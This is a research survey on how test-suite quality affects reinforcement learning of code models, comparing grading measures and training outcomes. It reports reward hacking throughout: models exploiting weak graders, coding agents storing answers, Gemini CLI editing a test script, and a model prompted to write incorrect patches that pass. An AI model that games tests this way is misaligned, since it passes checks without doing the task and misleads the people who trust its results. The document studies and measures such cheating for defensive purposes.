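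The researchers trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the method. Unless they told the models to look for exploits, cheating developed very slowly or not at all. In one run they show, the gap between the exploitable and secure graders' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the programs behind that gap were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the exploitable grader had too few tests.

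This seems to conflict with the LeetCode runs, where a smaller Qwen3 model learned to cheat every time. But in those runs a single exploit worked on all 992 problems, so every success made the same behaviour more likely on the next problem. EleutherAI's exploits differ from problem to problem, so a model that discovers one gains little on the others unless it learns a general tendency to look for loopholes.

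EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't easily learn a tendency to exploit weak tests, and checked this with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen3 fewer than 5%. The researchers hadn't yet repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, so the difference between model families could be specific to fine-tuning.

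The number of problems on which one exploit works may therefore matter more than the number of weak suites. Most of MBPP's natural gaps, like EleutherAI's exploits, are specific to single tasks. A fault in the shared code that runs every test is much more like the LeetCode weakness. This is an inference from a few experiments, though, and EleutherAI reports that changing the mix of exploits didn't speed up learning.

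### Weak suites in real software projects

Researchers added a weakness to most of these environments. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often existing tasks have one. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would pass a task's tests, then ran them and counted the task as hackable if at least one incorrect patch passed.

Rajan found that 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were hackable, which he reports as 28.5%. The model hacked nine of them in a single round of attempts, and the other five only after seeing why its earlier patches failed. All 14 belong to two software projects, so the rate may not hold for the other ten projects in the benchmark. Rajan also drew 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, and made one attempt at each. Only 16 attempts produced a usable result, and four of those succeeded,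 a reported rate of 25%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 50%.

These figures show that wrong patches can pass when a capable model deliberately writes them, but not that a model in training would write them. To get closer to an answer, Rajan collected the results of 134 systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that human programmers had rated equally difficult, the systems' pass rate was 14.14 points higher on the hackable tasks than on the others, and 123 of the systems did better on the hackable ones.

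The comparison is observational, because nobody changed the tests. Hackable tasks may be easier in ways that the human ratings don't capture. For example, a task that needs a small, simple fix may also have few tests. The gap was 25.64 points before the adjustment for difficulty. Adjusting with rough ratings removed nearly half of it, and finer ratings could remove more.

The gap is also much less certain than Rajan's 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points suggests. The interval treats the 134 systems as independent evidence, although all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. Adding more systems doesn't make it less likely that the 14 hackable tasks just happen to differ in difficulty from the other 35. If pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for this benchmark, comparing 14 tasks with 35 gives a margin of error of about 19 points either way,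 so the whole gap could be due to chance.

Even if weak tests raise the pass rate, the extra passes could come from honest errors. Rajan doesn't claim that repairing the tasks would improve training, and proposes an experiment on repaired and unrepaired tasks as the next step. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did a similar experiment with their software-repair tasks, and the new tests barely changed the model.

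### What hidden tests catch

A common way to detect cheating is to hold back some tests and check whether a program that passes the visible tests also passes the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues examined how well this works with three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. They gave each agent 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, along with files it could read and edit, and held back 30% of each problem's tests, capped at ten.

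On the 145 problems with sound tests, the hidden tests did little to help detect hacks. Only nine programs passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one, and two of those were hacks. The hidden tests also missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code, which passed every test because the benchmark's tests were poorly distributed. Some programs that tried to store answers failed even the visible tests, so the hidden tests weren't needed to catch them. GPT-5 did much better by reading the programs. On the submissions by Codex and Claude Code for these problems, it raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers could tell, missed no hacks.

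However, hidden tests can deny a reward to cheating programs even when nobody detects the cheating. On the problems with sound tests, the only hack that passed the hidden tests was one in which Gemini CLI edited the test script but still submitted a correct program. If the hidden tests had decided a training reward, none of the programs with stored answers would have earned it. The heuristic solutions that passed would have earned it, and only better tests would prevent that.

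The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents stored answers in nine of 27 attempts on these problems, compared with four of 435 on the sound ones. A test that rejects correct programs may leave no honest way to pass, so false negatives can lead to cheating as well as lost reward. A model trained on such tests would earn reward only for stored answers. However, nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, and the agents had already finished training.

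### Figures from AI companies

Some AI companies publish rates of cheating in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Gabor and colleagues summarize Anthropic's figures for a set of coding tasks that are prone to exploitation. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests on 5% of the tasks, and an automatic classifier flagged 14% of its attempts. For its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%.

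The drop is large, but we can't tell how much of it came from hardening the training environments, because the two models differ in many other ways. Gabor and colleagues also point out that Anthropic hasn't released the tasks or shown how accurate its classifier is. Isolating the effect of hardening would require a comparison on the same problems, like the one with LeetCode.

Closing every loophole may not be feasible in larger environments. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by Anthropic, which said that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. Deng and colleagues expect hardening to get more difficult as models become more capable and environments more complex.

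## Which measure of a test suite predicts training benefit

Comparing two test suites by training a model with each takes a lot of compute. Measuring some property of the suites beforehand would take much less, and could replace the comparison if it ranked the suites in the same order as the performance of the models trained with them. Researchers have used at least eight such measures, including the number of tests and the variety of errors the tests catch. Most of the evidence concerns grading accuracy, or how well a suite separates correct programs from wrong ones. No published experiment seems to have compared several measures as predictors of the gain from training.

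### Tests, lines and mutants

The number of tests is the easiest measure to obtain, but it is a poor proxy for quality. More tests give more chances to catch a bug, but *AetherCode* points out that many tests in older datasets violate the problem's constraints, and that even many random inputs may never include the special cases that expose subtle bugs.

The test suites that Ye and colleagues generated for TACO averaged about 107 tests per problem. Cutting them to about 20 lowered the share of wrong programs caught by less than one percentage point, whichever of 11 models had written the tests. The researchers had chosen those 20 using similar wrong programs, which helps the smaller suites catch them. They trained only with the smaller suites, so it's unknown whether the other tests would have improved the trained model. Average suite size can also mislead, since TACO's original suites average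 63.5 tests but two in five contain five or fewer.

Some evidence links the number of tests to training benefit. Cai, Zhu and colleagues got better models from larger versions of CodeContests+, but CodeContests-O beat the largest version despite having fewer than half as many tests. The number of tests may therefore help compare suites built the same way, but it is a bad guide to which way of building them is best.

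Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. People use it because a test can't expose a bug in code it never runs. *TestForge* (2025), which describes a system for generating test suites, calls coverage a weak proxy, because a test can run a line without checking that the result is right. Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. If a program has no special handling for an empty list, the tests can execute every line without ever trying an empty list. A small input may also execute every line of a brute-force program without revealing that it would time out on a large input. Ye and colleagues tried using coverage to select tests and found it ineffective for competition problems. No experiment seems to link coverage to training results.

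Mutation score suits a reward better than coverage does. A mutant is a copy of a correct program with a small deliberate fault, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to", and the score is the share of mutants that the suite rejects. *TestForge* treats mutation score as more robust than coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports only weak correlations between the two across individual suites when suite size is ignored. Averaging the results for each of the 13 models that wrote the suites made most of the correlations stronger. Coverage may therefore help to identify models that write good tests, but be of little use for judging a single suite.

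A test that always fails would reject every mutant, so a mutation score is meaningful only if correct programs pass the tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) therefore penalizes any test that fails on a correct repair. It also comes closest to a training experiment on mutation, with runs that vary which adversary generates the mutants and record how many software issues the model resolves. However, these runs compare sources of mutants, not suites with higher and lower scores. *MIST-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes tests and reports how many mutants those tests reject, which is again evidence about grading.

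Mutants may also differ from the mistakes that models make. A mutant is a correct program with a small edit, whereas a model's failed solution to a competition problem often uses the wrong algorithm.

### Error rates and the programs behind them

TPR and TNR, which J combines into one number, measure grading accuracy directly, and competition sites provide plenty of human submissions with verdicts for measuring them. These rates also have the best experimental link to training. In Rad and colleagues' experiments with random grading errors, the gains from training rose roughly in proportion to J. The CodeHacker experiment, which involved natural errors, raised TNR while TPR stayed almost constant and produced a better model, but it compared only one pair of runs.

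J was less informative in Zhang's MBPP experiment. It was well above zero, so in theory false positives should have gradually disappeared, but their share of rewards fell for only one of the three models. The other two may have needed more training.

The rates also depend on who wrote the programs. Fu and colleagues measured TNR separately on programs by three models:

| Author of the programs | CodeContests, public tests only | CodeContests, generated tests | Klear-CodeTest |
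|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.9% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.9% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.7% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

All three suites caught a smaller share of the wrong programs from DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of these models, than from the 7-billion-parameter model. This may be partly because a strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where bugs are subtle. The new tests' lead over the generated CodeContests tests also grew, from 1.4 points on the 7-billion-parameter model's programs to 5.3 on DeepSeek-R1's. Two suites that look equally good on a weak model's programs could therefore differ noticeably once the model has improved.

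Precision on the model's own programs avoids the mismatch between human and model errors, at least at the start of training. It also takes account of how often the model is right. Dividing the earlier formula through by p × TPR gives

precision = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (false-positive rate ÷ TPR)).

If two suites are run on the same programs, the one with the lower ratio of false-positive rate to TPR has the higher precision, whatever p is. The other suite can still have the higher J. The suite in the earlier example accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, which gives it a J of 0.85. A second suite that accepts 80% and 2% has a J of 0.78. But if 5% of the model's programs are correct, the second suite's precision is 68%, compared with 33% for the first.

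Before filtering, Chambon and colleagues' additional tests lowered J from 0.92 to 0.88 but raised precision at any given success rate. The training results were mixed, so they don't show which measure was the better guide. Training also used the filtered suites, whose error rates were different from those of the unfiltered ones. The main training evidence for precision alone is the HARDTESTS comparison, but recall improved there too.

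### Many tests that catch the same few errors

TNR gives every wrong program equal weight, even if a hundred of them share one mistake. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary matrix to measure how many different errors a set of wrong programs contains. Each row is a wrong program, each column is a test, and a 1 means that the program fails the test. In an invented example, programs A and B overflow on large numbers, C mishandles an empty list, D mishandles repeated values, and E makes the mistakes of both A and C.

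| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Tests 1 to 4 all catch the same three programs, so a suite of those four misses C and D. Tests 1, 5 and 6 together catch every program. On a set of 98 programs like A, plus C and D, the four-test suite would have a TNR of 98% but still miss two of the three mistakes.

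The matrix's rank is the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of the others. Here it is 3, because B repeats A, and E is A plus C. A matrix has as many independent columns as independent rows, so the columns of three tests (1, 5 and 6, for instance) determine the other three. A collected program that passes those three tests has zeros in their columns and therefore in all the others, so the three tests catch every collected program that the six catch. Sometimes fewer tests than the rank are enough. If the matrix held only two programs, one that fails only test 6 and one that fails tests 5 and 6, its rank would be 2, but test 6 would catch both.

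Luo and colleagues used this method to build a benchmark for test generators. For each problem, they chose as many wrong programs as the rank and looked for a set whose failures overlapped as little as possible. The benchmark has 9,347 programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions. Tests from the best combination of generation method and language model rejected only about 60% of these programs, whereas the Themis suites caught around 95% of the wrong programs in the Themis evaluation. The choice of wrong programs probably explains much of that difference.

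This makes the benchmark good at separating test generators, but its scores may not predict training benefit. Before choosing programs, Luo and colleagues removed those that failed more than 80% of the tests, because almost any suite catches them. A model in training may write such programs often. They also dropped problems on which a single test catches every wrong program, although such a test would be useful in training. More generally, the reward depends on how often the model makes each error, which the matrix ignores. Ignoring frequency could be an advantage later in training, when the common errors have changed.

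Zhang, Yan and colleagues did connect diversity to training. Their measure, Test case Space Polarization (TSP), is

TSP = (1 ÷ M) × Σ −(nₛ ÷ N) × log₂(nₛ ÷ N)

where M is the number of faulty programs, N is the number of tests, and nₛ is described as the frequency of a particular test s. For this to measure diversity, tests that fail the same programs presumably have to count as the same test. The sum is then the entropy of the failure patterns, which is higher when the tests are spread evenly over many patterns. In the example, all six tests have an entropy of 1.25 bits and tests 1, 5 and 6 alone have 1.58, even though both suites catch the same programs. TSP therefore penalizes redundancy and is easiest to interpret when suites are the same size.

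The RobustTests suites had a TSP 7% higher than those of CodeContests+ and produced the best model of the five methods. The other four methods gave LiveCodeBench scores within one point of each other, so the link between TSP and model performance depends heavily on RobustTests, whose run also used partial credit. The four runs with a binary reward and about 40 tests per problem are better evidence because their suites were similar in size but differed in quality. In those runs, higher TSP again went with higher scores, from 65.41% to 67.84%, but the middle two scores differed by only 0.09 points.

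In these runs, the more diverse suites (those with higher TSP) were also stricter, passing fewer of the model's programs. Some of the extra rejections were mistakes, since Zhang, Yan and colleagues found problems on which faulty tests persistently rejected correct programs as TSP rose. Isolating the effect of diversity would require two suites that reject the same share of the model's wrong programs, with one missing a single common bug and the other missing many rare ones.

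### Auditing each task before training

Leakiness is the share of a task's accepted programs that fail stricter tests. It equals 1 minus precision, calculated separately for each task from programs the model writes before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each starting model and ran them on both the original MBPP tests and the extra ones. A task has no score if none of its programs pass the original tests. Measuring leakiness on 250 training tasks requires 4,000 programs per model and no model updates, compared with about 6,400 programs in one of his training runs.

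He then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each task's leakiness with the share of its rewards that went to false positives during training. The correlation is 1 if two measures put the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Starting model | Tasks compared | Rank correlation | Tasks with leakiness above zero | Rank correlation among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 216 | 0.80 | 73 | 0.92 |
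| deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct | 200 | 0.81 | 68 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 164 | 0.70 | 56 | 0.79 |

The Qwen correlation was still 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the relationship. On the 77 training tasks that the Qwen audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

A strong correlation is not very surprising, because the audit and the training logs measure almost the same thing. Both record how many accepted programs fail the extra tests on the same tasks, and training changed the models only a little. The Qwen correlation was about as high late in training (0.76) as early on (0.77). A run that changed the model's behavior much more would be a harder test of whether the correlation holds.

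With only 16 samples, the audit also misses leaks. Every task it marked as leaky did leak, but training rollouts exposed 74 more leaky tasks among those it marked as clean. The missed tasks had a median of 14 accepted programs in the audit, and finding no false positives among 14 programs is compatible with a leakiness of up to 19%, by the usual 95% bound. Including these tasks barely changed the estimated total leak, which stayed at about 15% of accepted programs, but they help show which suites need repair.

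Repairs could focus on a few tasks, because 18 of the 250 task suites accounted for about half of the rewarded false positives. Those 18 were identified from the training logs, so the audit alone might not pick exactly the same ones. The worst tasks were fairly consistent across runs, though, and 13 of them were in the top 20 in all five Qwen runs. Ranking tasks by leakiness alone could also put the repairs in the wrong order, because a very leaky task yields few rewards if the model rarely passes it. On some of the worst tasks, the extra tests were at fault, so a repair might mean fixing those tests instead of the task's suite.

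The audit predicts where wrong code will earn reward, which Zhang explicitly distinguishes from predicting how much ability the model will lose. Overall, the models trained on the leaky suites lost little ability. Leakiness was similar across starting models, with pairwise correlations of 0.69 to 0.75, but its apparent effect on held-out tasks went in opposite directions for Qwen and DeepSeek.

Even within the Qwen runs, the loss didn't rise steadily with leakiness. It was 2.78 points on held-out tasks with medium leakiness and zero on the leakiest. The untrained model had never solved 17 of the 20 tasks in the leakiest group and had almost no ability there to lose, so the zero doesn't show that the worst leaks are harmless. The audit also compares tasks within one suite, and a correlation across tasks isn't enough to choose between two whole suites.

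### Suite quality and training gain side by side

The five suites that Cai, Zhu and colleagues used for training allow a rough comparison of several measures on one model. Across those suites, the rank correlation with the LiveCodeBench score is 0.9 for TNR, 0.8 for J, 0.3 for the number of tests and 0 for TPR. Precision calculated from their TPR and TNR ranks the suites in the same order as TNR, so its correlation is also 0.9.

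These figures are too uncertain to show which measure best predicts training benefit. The medium and large versions of CodeContests+ produced models only 0.4 points apart. If another run had reversed their order, J would have scored 0.9 and TNR 0.8. With five suites, a measure unrelated to training benefit has about a 4% chance of reaching 0.9. With eight such measures, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 is about 29%.

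Combining the studies gives more data points, but the points are harder to compare. The last column shows the change in LiveCodeBench pass@1, except for Zhang, who used held-out MBPP and HumanEval tasks.

| Comparison | Change in the suite | Change in the trained model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: TACO to HARDTESTS | Precision +18.2 points | +2.4 |
| Ye and colleagues: TACO to Themis | TNR +5.4 points | +1.0 (mean of four models) |
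| Shi and colleagues: CodeContests+ with added hacks | TNR about +11 points, TPR nearly unchanged | +2.8 |
| Cai, Zhu and colleagues: CodeContests+, small to large | TNR +3.4 points, TPR −1.9 | +3.1 |
| Cai, Zhu and colleagues: large CodeContests+ to CodeContests-O | TNR +1.5 points, TPR +5.6 | +5.0 |
| Zhang, Yan and colleagues: CodeContests+ to RobustTests, binary reward | TSP about 7% higher | +2.4 |
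| Ruan and colleagues: round 0 to round 3 | 12.6 points fewer attempts accepted | +3.7 |
| Chambon and colleagues: CodeContests with added tests | TNR +6.2 points, TPR −10.0, both before filtering | −1.1 to −2.0 |
| Zhang: MBPP to MBPP+ extra tests | Removes most false positives, about 15% of rewards | +0.2 |

The table omits Wang and colleagues' results because they give no overall score. It also omits Fu and colleagues' results because they trained against TACO's tests but measured their suite against CodeContests.

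Training gain has no simple relationship to TNR in these results. The gain per point of TNR is about 0.2 for Themis, 0.25 for the added hacks, 0.9 for the larger CodeContests+ and 3.3 for CodeContests-O, and it is negative for Chambon and colleagues. TPR also changed in some of these cases, but adjusting for it would mean estimating another effect from the same few results. The models also differed in size and training length, and several gains are small enough that a second run could change them noticeably.

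Different groups' measurements of the same test suite aren't on a common scale either. Four groups measured the error rates of the original CodeContests tests, and their figures imply different values of J. Cai, Zhu and colleagues' figures give 0.67, and Fu and colleagues' figures, for programs by language models, give 0.73. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs first and found a TPR of 99.0% and a TNR of 76.3% on problems without special checkers, which gives a J of 0.75. Chambon and colleagues' figures give 0.92, but their TPR is high by construction. The spread of 0.25 across the four groups is larger than the difference of 0.14 in J between CodeContests and CodeContests-O when one group measured both.

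Many of the measures also improve together. A valid test that catches a new bug raises TNR, J and precision, and often diversity too. Ranking the measures would require training the same model on the same problems with a dozen or more suites, several times per suite. The suites would have to be built so that each scores high on some measures and low on others.
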